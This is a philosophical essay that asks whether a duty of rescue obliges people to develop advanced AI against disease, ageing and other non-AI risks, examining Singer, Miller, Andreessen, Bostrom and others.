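# Whether a duty of rescue obliges anyone to develop AI against non-AI risks

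## What is the duty of rescue, and why would it bear on AI?

The duty of rescue is the duty to save a person from death or serious harm when one can do so without unreasonable risk or sacrifice. Almost everyone accepts it in some form. Miller points out in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* that philosophers have used it as a starting point for arguments about famine relief, refugees and the donation of blood and bone marrow. Anyone who accepts that we must pull a drowning stranger out of the water accepts that we sometimes owe strangers more than to leave them alone, but can still dispute how much more.

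Some writers on artificial intelligence now reason in a similar way. Advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, including research, might find cures that human scientists have not found and help to prevent wars and contain pandemics. If it could save people who now die from disease and war, and we decline to build it, then perhaps we are like someone who watches a stranger drown.

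The classic discussion of rescue started from a person wading into a pond, which endangers nobody else. The comparison with AI is weak in this respect because advanced AI could cause an AI catastrophe, in which AI kills most or all people or permanently takes control from them. So the duty that some people want to derive is a duty to carry out a rescue that endangers people other than the rescuer.

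### Singer's drowning child

When the philosopher Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* in November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and donors had given a total of about £65 million. Singer (1972) argued that people in rich countries who gave nothing were doing wrong, and he derived this from a principle he expected most readers to accept.

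Singer gave a strong and a weak version of the principle. According to the strong version, if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so. According to the weak version, we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. In Singer's example, a man walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. Under both versions, he ought to wade in and pull the child out, because muddying his clothes is insignificant compared with the child's death.

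The two versions have different implications when helping requires a large sacrifice. Under the strong version, a donor must keep giving until a further gift would cause the donor's own family as much suffering as it relieved elsewhere. Under the weak version, the donor may stop once a further gift would mean sacrificing something morally significant. Singer believed the strong version but argued from the weak one because it was harder to deny. In a later postscript he conceded that the weak version was too weak. It leaves each reader to decide what counts as morally significant, so a reader who sincerely thinks that dressing fashionably matters can avoid the duty.

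Neither version mentions distance, so a refugee ten thousand miles away has the same claim as a neighbour's child. Under both versions, the duty stays the same when other people could help, so a bystander must still save a drowning child even if five others do nothing. Singer added in the postscript that he had never meant to confine the argument to emergencies or to handing out food. He thought aid should take whatever form works best, and that agricultural development was usually a better long-term investment than famine relief. An advocate of AI could argue that if investing in better farming can fulfil the duty, investing in AI that does medical research might too.

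But advocates of the AI argument tend to pass over Singer's explanation of "comparable moral importance." A rescuer sacrifices something comparable if the rescue causes something else comparably bad to happen, or if it involves doing something wrong in itself. Saving a child from a shallow pond does neither. The principle would not require a rescue that killed as many people as it saved, or one that wrongly endangered people. Singer's principle therefore cannot by itself show that anyone must build a dangerous machine. That also requires showing that the danger is not comparably bad and that imposing it is not wrong.

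### Rescue and beneficence

Beneficence is the broader duty to help others, and it usually leaves the helper some choice of whom to help, when and how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* describes a continuum from weak obligations, such as holding a heavy door for someone, through strict ones, such as helping the injured passenger in the next seat after a car crash that left you unhurt, to heroic sacrifices that nobody can demand. Kant thought everyone has a duty to be beneficent according to their means, and that nobody can fix in the abstract how far the duty goes. A few philosophers, including Bernard Gert, hold that outside special roles such as that of a doctor, we have a duty not to harm but no duty to help.

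Rescue sits at the strict end. One influential account makes it a duty for a person to help when four conditions hold:

- someone else risks losing something basic, such as life or health;
- the helper's action, alone or with others, is necessary to prevent the loss;
- the action is likely to prevent it;
- the action brings no significant risk, cost or burden to the helper, and the benefit to the victim outweighs whatever burden there is.

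If developing AI falls under a duty of beneficence, a talented engineer who prefers to design bridges or teach does nothing wrong, since there are many ways of doing good and she has picked one. If it falls under a duty of rescue, her choice is wrong in the way that walking past a child drowning in a pond is wrong. The conditions of necessity and likelihood cast doubt on the claim that it is rescue, because other means might save the same people and nobody knows that the AI would work.

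The four conditions also leave out third parties, since they concern only the burden on the helper and the benefit to the victim. This is not a serious fault in an account made for car crashes and swimming accidents. But an argument for a rescue that puts third parties at risk needs further premises, which the pond case cannot supply.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Duties to help are positive duties, and duties not to harm are negative duties. Most moral philosophers who are not consequentialists think that it takes more to justify harming someone than to justify failing to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* discusses a case from Frances Kamm in which a driver is taking five people to hospital for an antivenom. One healthy person blocks the road, and the driver will be too late unless she drives over him. It seems wrong to drive over him, even though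 the five will die if she stops.

Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by the agent's role in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. An agent who starts the sequence, or keeps it going when it would have stopped, does harm. An agent who fails to stop it, or who removes an obstacle that would have stopped it, allows harm. Warren Quinn tried to explain why this distinction matters morally. If others could rightly kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you stood to lose, he argued, your body would not really be yours but would belong to the community, to use where it did most good. To have a real say over your own body, you need a right against harm that can hold even when others' needs are greater. Frances Howard-Snyder has replied that Quinn shows only that some rights must take precedence, and that he identifies nothing special about negative rights.

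James Rachels attacked the distinction between killing and letting die with two stories. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones goes to the bathroom meaning to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Jones only lets his cousin die, yet he seems no better than Smith, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Quinn's answer is the most useful one for the case of AI. He held that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, and tells us little about how bad the act is when it is unjustified. Ordinary citizens need a stronger reason than the police do to enter your home without permission, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Similarly, it may take far less to justify letting someone die than to justify killing, while letting someone die without any justification,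 as Jones did, is just as bad as an unjustified killing.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, deny that the difference between doing harm and allowing it matters in itself. In their view, the driver should consider only how many people will die.

Under this distinction, someone who never builds advanced AI lets existing diseases continue, while someone whose AI kills people has started a new sequence of events that ends in their deaths. The machine's own agency complicates this a little, and Fiona Woollard has argued that how the distinction applies to people who design machines depends partly on norms and conventions that society has yet to establish. Even so, anyone who accepts the distinction will ask for a stronger justification from the person who builds than from the person who refrains.

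### "A form of murder"

The best-known version of the AI argument comes from Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist and cofounder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, wrote that AI can save lives "if we let it" and can fix scores of common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics to friendly fire in war. He claimed that any slowing of AI will therefore lead to deaths, and that deaths a blocked AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". The manifesto gives little argument for these claims, and Jones (2023), in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*, counted 113 uses of "We believe" in it.

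The first group is people who do not build advanced AI, such as a founder who never starts a company or a researcher who works on something else. In Foot's terms, they fail to stop a sequence that they did not start. At most they let people die, and they may not even do that in any sense that deserves blame, since it is an open question whether the machine would have worked and whether they had a duty to make it. Rachels's case of Jones shows that letting someone die can be as wicked as murder, but Jones wanted the boy dead, whereas a researcher who avoids AI because she fears what it might do does not want anyone to die.

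Andreessen, however, targets people who stop a rescue that others want to carry out. He wrote of AI that was "prevented from existing", and Axios, in *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says*, took him to mean any pause on AI development that leads to deaths. Stopping a rescue is a different act from declining to rescue, and it is harder to classify.

Philosophers have discussed cases in which someone removes help that would have saved another person. Jeff McMahan describes a person who leaps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has spread underneath. An enemy of the falling person whisks the net away, and seems thereby to kill him. Another man learns that, through a misunderstanding, his accountant is about to sign away a tenth of his income to save people in a poor village, and he telephones to stop the payment. He too cuts off help by an action, but he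 seems only to let people die. McMahan's explanation is that someone who withdraws protection merely allows harm only if he provided the protection himself, and only if it either still depends on him or has not yet begun to work. Matthew Hanser puts all such cases in a separate category, "preventing people from being saved". He thinks this is normally on a par with allowing harm, but worse when the means of rescue do not belong to the person who takes them away.

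Here Andreessen has the makings of a serious charge. A government that bans advanced AI does not own the private laboratories it closes, or the chips in them. On Hanser's view a ban of this kind would be worse than a mere failure to help, and McMahan's test seems to push it towards doing harm. (McMahan was writing about protection that somebody had already provided, and it is not clear how far his test stretches to a net that nobody has woven yet.)

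The charge omits the reason for the ban. Samuel Rickless argues that our verdict on the enemy depends largely on his malice, and that a passer-by who moved the same net to catch five other people would merely be allowing the one to die. Suppose a fire crew can reach a burning building in time only by driving at full speed through a crowded market. A police officer who stops the engine also prevents a rescue. Nobody would call her a murderer, though we would blame her if she had badly misjudged the danger. People who want to halt advanced AI because they fear a catastrophe claim to be in her position. Whether they are right depends on how large the danger is and how many people the rescue would reach, and labelling their act settles neither question.

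Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the names of a campaign of demoralisation against technology, and does not weigh the danger itself. A writer at Fortune (2023) responded by asking about the lives that AI could, just as theoretically, end, and doubted that anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine. That doubt somewhat weakens Andreessen's claim about "any deceleration", because a halt to advanced AI could still allow the narrow, more specialised AI tools that already do medical work.

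Andreessen could fall back on consequentialism and say that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter. Deaths from a ban would then weigh as much as deaths by violence, but so would deaths from an AI catastrophe, and he would owe an estimate of both. The word "murder" gets its force from the ordinary belief that killing is especially wrong, and under that belief the heavier burden of justification falls on whoever builds the dangerous machine.

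### Who makes the argument now

Andreessen's firm still promotes his claim. On 1 January 2026, Andreessen Horowitz reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a podcast from October 2023 about the manifesto. As Axios observed, early AI investors such as Andreessen stand to gain a great deal from what he recommends. That is a reason to check his premises carefully, though it does not make any of them false.

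The philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), makes a more careful case. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient, but without it the patient will die a little later anyway. He concludes that people alive today can expect to live longer if someone develops superintelligence reasonably soon, even if the chance of catastrophe is high.

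This is a claim about life expectancy. Bostrom does not say that refusing to build superintelligence is wrong, let alone murder. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Andreessen's sentence, taken literally, implies that this pause would be wrong.

Something could lengthen our lives without anyone having a duty to do it. A patient may refuse an operation even if it is their best chance, and a surgeon who thinks the odds are good does not have a duty to operate on everyone in the waiting room. Bostrom's conclusion could be correct and still leave open whether any company or government has a duty to act on it.

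### The argument in six premises

Neither Andreessen nor Bostrom sets out the steps that would turn the promise of AI into a duty. The strongest version takes its moral starting point from Singer and its facts from the hopes that both writers have for the technology:

1. We must save people from death or serious harm when we can do so at reasonable cost.
2. This duty extends to victims whom nobody can name in advance, and to means of rescue that nobody has invented yet.
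3. Advanced AI would save many people from non-AI risks (threats to life such as disease, ageing, war and natural disasters, which do not come from AI), and nothing safer would do as well.
4. It is permissible to endanger other people in the course of building it.
5. Where building it is permissible, it is also obligatory.
6. Neither the lack of consent from the people in danger nor the cost to the rescuer cancels the duty.

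If all six are true, whoever is able to build advanced AI does wrong by not building it.

Few people will dispute premise 1, which is the pond case in general form. Premise 2 extends the duty from one visible child to statistical lives, meaning people whom a future treatment will save but whom nobody can identify today. Singer would probably accept this extension. Miller, who holds that the duty arises from a direct physical encounter between rescuer and victim, would not. Premise 3 makes two factual claims, and the second is easy to miss. If narrow AI or ordinary medical research could save most of the same people without the danger, the duty would be to pursue those instead.

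The distinction between doing and allowing harm threatens premise 4, because builders of advanced AI need a justification for the danger they create, and the good they hope to do may not supply one. Premise 5 is a substantive claim, because many acts are permissible but not required, including some that save lives. Someone who accepted the first four premises but rejected this one would hold that AI companies may build advanced AI, but that nobody wrongs the sick by declining to. Premise 6 deals with two objections that might still defeat the duty, that billions of people have not agreed to the risk and that rescuers are not bound to give up everything they have.

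For consequentialists, who hold that only results matter, premises 4 to 6 reduce to comparing the lives that advanced AI would probably save with the lives that would probably be lost because of it. Whether we must develop it then depends entirely on those estimates. Everyone else has to defend each premise separately, and the following sections test the premises in turn.

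## Does the duty cover people who can be saved only by something not yet invented?

Singer's principle allows premise 2, which extends the duty to unnamed victims and to means of rescue not yet invented. David Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, believes in a strong duty of rescue, but its scope is too narrow to cover the AI argument.

### Miller on rescuer and victim

In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, Miller argues that rescue is a duty of justice. The victim has a right to be rescued, a passer-by who does nothing wrongs her, and other people may force him to act. Suppose a bather is struggling while a strong swimmer looks on complacently, and a woman on the beach cannot swim. Miller thinks the woman may threaten to throw the swimmer's expensive camera into the sea and, if he ignores her, throw in the lens to show that she is serious. Ordinarily we may not threaten or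 destroy people's property because they give too little to charity.

Miller's main case against Singer concerns a relief worker hurrying to catch the weekly plane to Africa, where he is to direct a famine relief operation that will stall without him. On the way he sees a child drowning. Miller thinks the worker must save the child and miss the plane, although more people will die as a result. If Miller is right, the duty of rescue cannot simply be an application of a general duty to prevent as much harm as possible.

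A consequentialist can reply that the man should catch his plane, and that our contrary feeling is a quirk of psychology. Or the consequentialist can treat "save the person in front of you" as a rule that usually works out best, because the child will certainly drown if the man leaves, whereas somebody else may turn up to run the relief operation. Miller answers that most of us would still think the man must save the child even if we knew that nobody else would turn up.

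Miller grants that distance has no moral significance in itself, so he has to explain how a chance meeting can create such a strong duty. He points to things that usually come with being close. A nearby rescuer is often the only person who can help, which leaves the victim uniquely vulnerable to his decision. The two people are usually face to face, and it would be appalling to confront someone in desperate straits and leave because helping was inconvenient. We also claim a kind of authority over the space around our bodies, and Miller suggests that this makes us responsible for harm that happens inside it. He also has a practical reason for keeping the duty narrow. If everyone we could easily save had a right to our help, however far away they were, we might have little freedom left. A duty that covers only chance meetings would restrict our freedom very little, because few of us will ever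 find ourselves beside a drowning stranger.

Nobody who works on AI stands in this relation to the people it might save. A woman dying of cancer in a distant city does not depend on one engineer's decision and has never met him. On Miller's account, she has no right to have him build anything. He has some reason to help her if he can, as anyone does, but nobody may force him to.

Miller's relief worker example also raises a problem for advocates of AI who appeal to the pond. They assume that our certainty about saving one drowning child grows with the number of patients a machine might cure. But suppose an AI researcher passes the pond on her way to finish a system that will save ten people. If she must stop for the child, then our certainty about the pond was never a belief that we should save as many people as possible, and we cannot assume that it grows with the numbers. Numbers do matter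 at some point, since far fewer of us would be confident that she should stop if a million people would die unless she reached her laboratory. Miller's example shows only that the duty to the child does not come from a duty to save the most people.

Miller's account is weakest where someone can help from far away. He considers a drone operator who spots a person in danger through a remote camera and has the only drone in the area. The victim is uniquely vulnerable to the operator, and Miller accepts that if we think the operator has a duty, we must either loosen the link between duty and closeness or revise our idea of closeness. Frances Kamm, who also thinks that nearness matters, prefers the second option. She imagines people with arms long enough to stretch across India. Such a person's hands could be near a drowning child even when she was far away, and Kamm proposes that someone who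 controls a means of rescue close to the victim counts as close. Miller replies that such arms would radically change our understanding of moral agency, so the example is an unreliable guide to the world we live in.

Advanced AI might work like Kamm's long arms by letting its owner act almost anywhere. A company that already had a system able to cure a disease, and kept it locked away, would look uncomfortably like a drone operator who flies away from someone she could save. But Kamm's argument applies to people who already control the means of rescue, and an engineer who has not built anything yet does not control any, even if she could build them one day.

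### Identified and statistical lives

Bioethicists have invoked a duty of rescue in disputes about organ donation, drugs for rare diseases and expensive care for the dying. Rulli and Millum (2014), in *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, defend such a duty but object that their colleagues treat its limits as settled. They accept that anyone who can prevent serious harm to another person with minimal sacrifice must do so, but they find the duty unclear beyond that. Many people think a man should push his sports car in front of a train if that is the only way to save a child on the line, which suggests that the duty can require much more than a minimal sacrifice. Opportunities for easy rescue are also numerous. Scientists running a trial in sub-Saharan Africa could easily give antimalarial drugs to a participant who develops cerebral malaria, but they could do the same for many people outside the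 trial, and a scientist who never meets a patient could send money.

One way to stop the duty from spreading is to limit it to identified victims, meaning particular people we can pick out, and exclude statistical lives. We already feel more strongly about identified victims. In 1987 Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, died after Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant in Oregon. Television covered the case widely, and the public was outraged. Oregon's legislature eventually chose to extend healthcare to many more people instead of paying for costly procedures for a few, but most of the people who benefited had no comparable story for television to cover.

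Rulli and Millum argue that the preference for identified victims has no moral basis. We must save the drowning child even if we have no idea who she is, so knowing the victim's identity cannot be what counts. Being close to the victim or able to single her out does not seem to be what counts either, since people in Calcutta can single out the malnourished children they pass in the street, and most regard giving to them as charity. Rulli and Millum think this leaves only salience. Some victims catch our attention because they have a moving story or gruesome symptoms, which is no reason to favour them over others whose need is as great. Miller could answer that thousands of people pass each child in Calcutta, so she does not depend on any one of them. That would protect his own account, but not the view that being identified is enough.

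A better defence of the preference appeals to how much each person stands to lose. Suppose we can pay either to free one trapped miner, who will otherwise die, or to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of death from each of 2,000 factory workers. The safety measure would save about two lives and the rescue would save one. Yet if we choose the safety measure, the miner can complain that we have left him to certain death, while if we choose the rescue, no worker can complain of anything worse than a one-in-a-thousand risk. But we know now that about two workers will die if we rescue the miner, and each of them will lose as much as he would have.

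Sarah Chan and John Harris, two bioethicists at Manchester, make a similar point about future people in *Free Riders and Pious Sons* (2008). They imagine someone putting a poison into the water supply that stays inactive for two hundred years. It will kill nobody alive today, and we cannot name a single victim, but it would be absurd to call the act harmless. They conclude that we have the same reason to benefit future people as to benefit present ones. The example supports a duty not to harm people we cannot name. A duty to help them follows only if harming and failing to help are morally equivalent, which most non-consequentialists deny.

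Still, being unable to name the victims is a poor reason to deny that we have any duty to them, and the objection hardly applies to some of the risks that advanced AI might reduce. The victims of the next pandemic are statistical lives in the full sense, but the victims of ageing are not, since they include everyone now alive who does not die of something else first. Each of them stands to lose their life, as the miner does. We cannot know which of them would still be alive when a treatment arrived, but that uncertainty arises because the treatment does not exist yet.

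### Must a rescuer make herself able to rescue?

Nobody has a duty to rescue a drowning child they cannot reach. By the same reasoning, nobody today violates a duty of rescue by not using an AI that does not exist. Anyone who argues for a duty to develop such an AI therefore needs to show that there is an earlier duty to create the means of rescue.

Miller comes close to addressing this question. He says that a bystander would do wrong if he handcuffed himself to a tree to avoid the burden of saving someone, but he denies that we have any prior duty to put ourselves where we are likely to have to rescue someone. He calls a person who deliberately stays away from such places "something of a moral louse", but thinks this person does not wrong the victims he might have saved. Miller allows that we may owe it to others not to disable ourselves so badly that we could never rescue anyone, and perhaps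 also to learn basic skills such as first aid. He notes that Chiara Cordelli has argued at length for duties of this kind.

The man at the tree destroys his ability to help in order to escape the claim of a victim already in front of him. Someone who never acquired the ability isn't escaping anyone's claim, but he can still have done wrong. Imagine that a lifeguard keeps no boat, although swimmers on her beach sometimes get into trouble farther out than she can swim, and a man drowns there. She could not have reached him, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. She took the job, the swimmers relied on her, and having a boat ready was part of what she had agreed to do. She did wrong weeks earlier, before anyone was in danger, and she wronged a man she could not have named at the time.

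A lifeguard who fails to make herself able to rescue people can act as wrongly as one who handcuffs herself to a tree. But this depends on her job. A writer in The Philosophers' Magazine notes that lifeguards, firefighters and United States Marines have chosen more demanding duties of rescue than a passer-by has. A woman who lives beside the same beach and never agreed to guard it does nothing wrong by not owning a boat. AI companies are mostly in her position. A company that had taken public money on a promise to find a cure would be closer to the lifeguard's position.

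Now suppose the beach has no lifeguard and several people drown there every summer. It is harder to say that nobody has a duty to prepare. Garrett, in *Collectivizing Rescue Obligations in Bioethics*, argues that talk of rescue in medicine gets much of its force from a mistaken picture of emergencies as random, unforeseen events between individuals. The drownings on this beach are foreseeable. Miller himself says that where people are very likely to need rescuing, paid professionals should do it. The village ought to hire a lifeguard and buy a boat, and a villager who refuses to pay a fair share does wrong, although no villager has to build a boat alone.

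Deaths from disease and old age are at least as foreseeable as deaths on that beach, so societies should prepare to prevent them. This is a useful point for advocates of AI, but the lifeguard example supports nothing stronger. Boats already exist, and people know that they work and what they cost. If nobody had ever built a boat that could survive the surf off this village, and engineers disagreed about whether anyone could, the village might pay for some experiments. It would also have good reason to put up warning signs, teach children to swim and train stronger swimmers. Its duty is to prepare sensibly, and if the council spent its whole safety budget on experimental boats, a family whose son drowned in the meantime would have a grievance.

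Rulli and Millum reach a similar view of public institutions. A health service, unlike an individual, owes something to everyone in the particular population it serves. It should therefore give priority only to rescues that are feasible and fairly cheap, since money spent on a very costly rescue comes out of the care of other members. They also think that many emergencies exist only because institutions work badly, as when Indian states fail to provide children with life-saving vaccines. A government that took this duty seriously might put some money into AI for medicine, but it could not give a machine of unknown feasibility first claim on its budget.

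### Is scientific research a duty?

Bioethicists have argued over whether we have a duty to create new means of rescue. In *Scientific Research Is a Moral Duty*, Harris (2005) claimed that people have a duty to support medical research and sometimes to take part in it. One of his grounds is that we must prevent serious harm when we reasonably can, and research is often necessary to relieve the need that disease creates. For the duty to apply, he says, the research must be well designed and have a reasonable prospect of producing knowledge that will benefit people, and the expected good must justify the burden on research subjects, individuals and society.

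Harris's other argument is about fairness. We accept vaccines and antibiotics that earlier research made possible, and a person who takes the benefits without contributing is a free rider. He compares taking part in research with jury service, which British law makes compulsory although it can take weeks. Most of the contributions he had in mind are much less demanding, such as giving a blood sample despite hating needles, or giving permission to keep tissue that a surgeon has already removed.

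The philosopher Iain Brassington has criticised both arguments, in a 2007 article and later in *Bioscience and the Duty to Research, Part 2*, a chapter of his book *Bioscience and the Good Life*. He objects to the argument from fairness on the grounds that many things have improved his life without creating an obligation. He has never been seriously ill, so learning Latin at school may have done more for him than medicine has, but it would be odd to conclude that his first duty is to promote Latin. Chan and Harris reply that the duty concerns valuable institutions from which we go on accepting benefits, and that paying some tax may not cover our share. Someone who pays 50p for a £10 ride is still riding largely at other people's expense. This is a fair reply for medical research as a whole, but it gives little support to a duty to develop advanced AI, from which nobody has yet accepted any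 benefit.

Brassington objects to the argument from rescue on the grounds that research is not rescue. Rescuing a swimmer means saving her from a danger she is already in. Closing the pool beforehand or teaching her to swim prevents the danger, and he thinks research is more like that. You don't fulfill your duty to a drowning man by going off to study better methods of artificial respiration. A rescue also has a clear end, such as when a child is out of the pool, whereas there is always more research to do.

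Chan and Harris, answering Brassington's earlier article, argue that the duty to prevent harm applies before an emergency begins. If you know that a child is likely to drown tomorrow unless you fence your swimming pool, you must put up the fence today. Similarly, a society that builds a hospital invests in rescues that are not yet necessary, and it plainly has strong reason to do so. They also note that research can save people who are already alive. That seems the best answer to Brassington's distinction, because a patient with a fatal illness is in danger now, and a cure that arrived in time would rescue her in the ordinary sense of the word. But you have a special responsibility for the pool because you own it, and we already know how to build fences and hospitals, so neither example establishes a duty to invent something.

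Brassington's other point holds up better against these replies. He argues that even if research can be a form of rescue, it is rarely the best form. Suppose morality requires each of us to spend five units of effort on rescue. Someone who spends all five on feeding the hungry and crewing lifeboats has done nothing blameworthy, and if she may leave out research, then research is not a duty. Chan and Harris answer that an obligation does not vanish because others compete with it. A research volunteer who passes a drowning child should stop to help, then return to the laboratory the next day. They add that most of us can do both.

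That argument is convincing for a blood sample. *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* argues similarly that researchers should be allowed to use patients' health records as part of a collective duty of easy rescue. Such contributions require so little that they hardly compete with anything. Building advanced AI takes whole careers and very large sums of money, which could be used to save lives in other ways, so Brassington's question about priorities fully applies. The exchange ended without agreement. In *Defending the Duty to Research?*, Brassington (2011) called the defence by Chan and Harris not powerful, and in a later chapter he still holds that future malaria sufferers are not wronged when we spend our money on grain for the hungry.

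### The Dragon-Tyrant

Nick Bostrom makes a similar case in *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (2005), a story about a dragon that rules the planet and devours thousands of people every day. Priests and magicians curse it, warriors attack it and chemists poison it, all without success. Eventually the people and their king join forces and kill it. The dragon stands for ageing, and the story is meant to persuade us that we have an obligation to fight ageing instead of accepting it.

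The fable suits premise 2 well, since its victims can be saved only by something that nobody has when the story begins. It also shows that our reactions are inconsistent, since we would be horrified by a monster that ate thousands of people a day, but few of us are horrified by old age. Rulli and Millum's remarks about salience support Bostrom here. If a vivid story is no reason to help one person more than another, then the lack of a vivid villain is no reason to neglect people who are dying of old age.

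But the dragon in Bostrom's fable is a simpler threat than ageing. Killing the dragon ends the danger, whereas ageing involves many diseases, and a treatment for one leaves people exposed to the rest. The narrator also finds it hard to decide whether the people who made the failed attacks were brave or foolish, and nobody would claim that a villager with a sword had a duty to join them. The villagers did plausibly owe one another an effort to find out whether anything could kill the dragon. That supports research into ageing, including research with narrow AI. It does not establish which weapon to build, and the fable does not consider a weapon that might destroy the kingdom along with the dragon.

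### When the rescue may not work

One of the four conditions for a strict duty to help is a likelihood of success, which is hard for an unproven technology to meet. The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of a child drowning in deep, turbulent water, where anyone who dives in has an 80% chance of drowning and only a 10% chance of saving the child. Unless you are the lifeguard, you have a good excuse for staying on the bank. But if you could throw a rope from the bank with the same 10% chance of saving the child, you would obviously have to throw it.

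A small chance of success reduces how much the victim can ask of us, but it does not cancel the duty. As a rough rule, if we would have to spend up to £10,000 on a rescue that was certain to succeed, we would have to spend up to £1,000 on one with a one in ten chance, and a penny on one with a one in a million chance. The date of the rescue should not matter in itself. Chan and Harris argue persuasively that today's rescue seems more urgent than next year's mainly because something might happen in the meantime that makes next year's unnecessary. If both were certain to be needed and to succeed, the delay alone would be no reason to prefer the earlier one.

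For AI, the rescue depends on four uncertain steps. Someone has to succeed in building the system, the system has to find a treatment, the treatment has to reach patients in time, and the person who is supposed to have the duty has to make a difference to all this. To illustrate, if each step had an even chance, independently of the others, the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent. A person who is confident that advanced AI is coming will put the first chance much higher, but she should also put the last much lower, because the system would probably arrive without her.

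Advocates can reply that the number of lives at stake makes up for the low odds, as Chan and Harris do when they compare £5 for research with £5 for famine relief. A one in a million chance of saving a million people saves one person on average, so on a simple calculation it is worth as much as pulling one child out of a pond. But each of the million people gains only a one in a million chance of being saved, and so has only a very weak claim on us. Philosophers disagree deeply about whether a million such claims add up to one strong claim. Consequentialists add them together, but Miller, who thinks the duty runs from one person to another, has no reason to. The pond example can't settle the question because it involves only one child, whose life is at stake.

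### Beneficence instead of rescue

If the duty of rescue does not cover people who can be saved only by something not yet invented, an advocate of developing AI can appeal instead to beneficence, which does not require an encounter, an identified victim or an emergency. Sandra Shapshay and Kenneth Pimple make a similar argument about medical research in *Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty*. They agree with Harris that research is an important social good, but hold that his principles support only a discretionary obligation to help others and give something back, and that taking part in research is one of many good ways to meet it.

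Discretion in how to help rules out the claim that a particular person must build advanced AI, but it is a weaker objection to the same claim about a whole society. Schroeder, in *Imperfect Duties, Group Obligations, and Beneficence*, proposes that groups, not individuals, hold duties of this kind. A society might then have a firm duty to do something about disease, even though none of its members has a duty to work on it. That duty would require building advanced AI only if no other response to disease were good enough.

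The size of the stakes might remove this discretion. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the principle that when a great deal is at stake and the considerations on the other side are comparatively minor, one ought to choose an option close to the best. If advanced AI could save millions of lives, an engineer's preference for building bridges would look minor. The philosopher Charlotte Unruh disputes the principle, arguing that non-consequentialists can deny that beneficence always creates a duty to help unless our own interests outweigh it. Her view fits the ordinary thought that some help, however valuable, is generous rather than required.

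Even if the Forum writer is right, the principle is not enough to establish a duty to develop AI. The writer recommends it as a modest principle, compatible with the view that some acts are wrong however much good they would do, so it does not permit overriding a serious moral constraint. If building advanced AI would wrongly endanger other people, the principle does not require anyone to build it.

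## What could advanced AI save people from, and could anything safer do it?

Premise 3 is that advanced AI would save many people from non-AI risks and that nothing safer would do as well. A dangerous rescue isn't justified if a safer one would work as well. Suppose a man is stuck behind a locked steel door in a block of flats. You could blow the door open, but the caretaker has a key, so you should fetch the caretaker instead. If the caretaker is an hour away and the man has ten minutes of air left, explosives become a serious option. So we need to know how many people advanced AI could save and how soon, and whether anything safer could save them in the same time.

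### Disease and ageing

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. Most of these deaths are from age-related illness or other medical problems, and Bostrom hopes that superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore the old to youthful health. He imagines doctors regrowing neurons lost to Alzheimer's and destroying every cell of a tumour without the side effects of chemotherapy. He takes these possibilities largely for granted and refers readers to earlier writers, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

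In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei guessed that AI systems that together amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. McCarty's reply, *Levers for Biological Progress*, lists the results Amodei foresees, including the prevention and treatment of nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and the elimination of most cancers.

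Amodei claims that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiments. Some discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Since most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, many AI systems could pursue them at the same time. Amodei concludes that a large supply of talented researchers, human or artificial, could make these discoveries at least ten times as fast.

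Repeated success is weaker evidence of a scientist's skill than it seems, because one famous discovery brings her grants, equipment and good students that help her make the next. CRISPR's potential is also easy to see in hindsight, and nobody knows how many other curiosities of bacteria lead nowhere. But at least part of the 25-year delay seems to have been a failure of imagination, and an AI system that had read everything biologists have published might have noticed its potential sooner.

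Amodei accepts that intelligence cannot speed up everything. Cells take time to grow, experiments on animals can take months, and experiments on people often take years. He is very sceptical that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year. He calls his forecasts guesses and says they describe a world in which everything goes right.

Bostrom is more cautious about speed, at least for systems just short of general human ability. He thinks they are unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, because many new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach patients around the world. Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and detecting such a small benefit takes a huge study. Approval is much quicker when something works very well, as with the mRNA vaccines against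 COVID-19, which took nine months.

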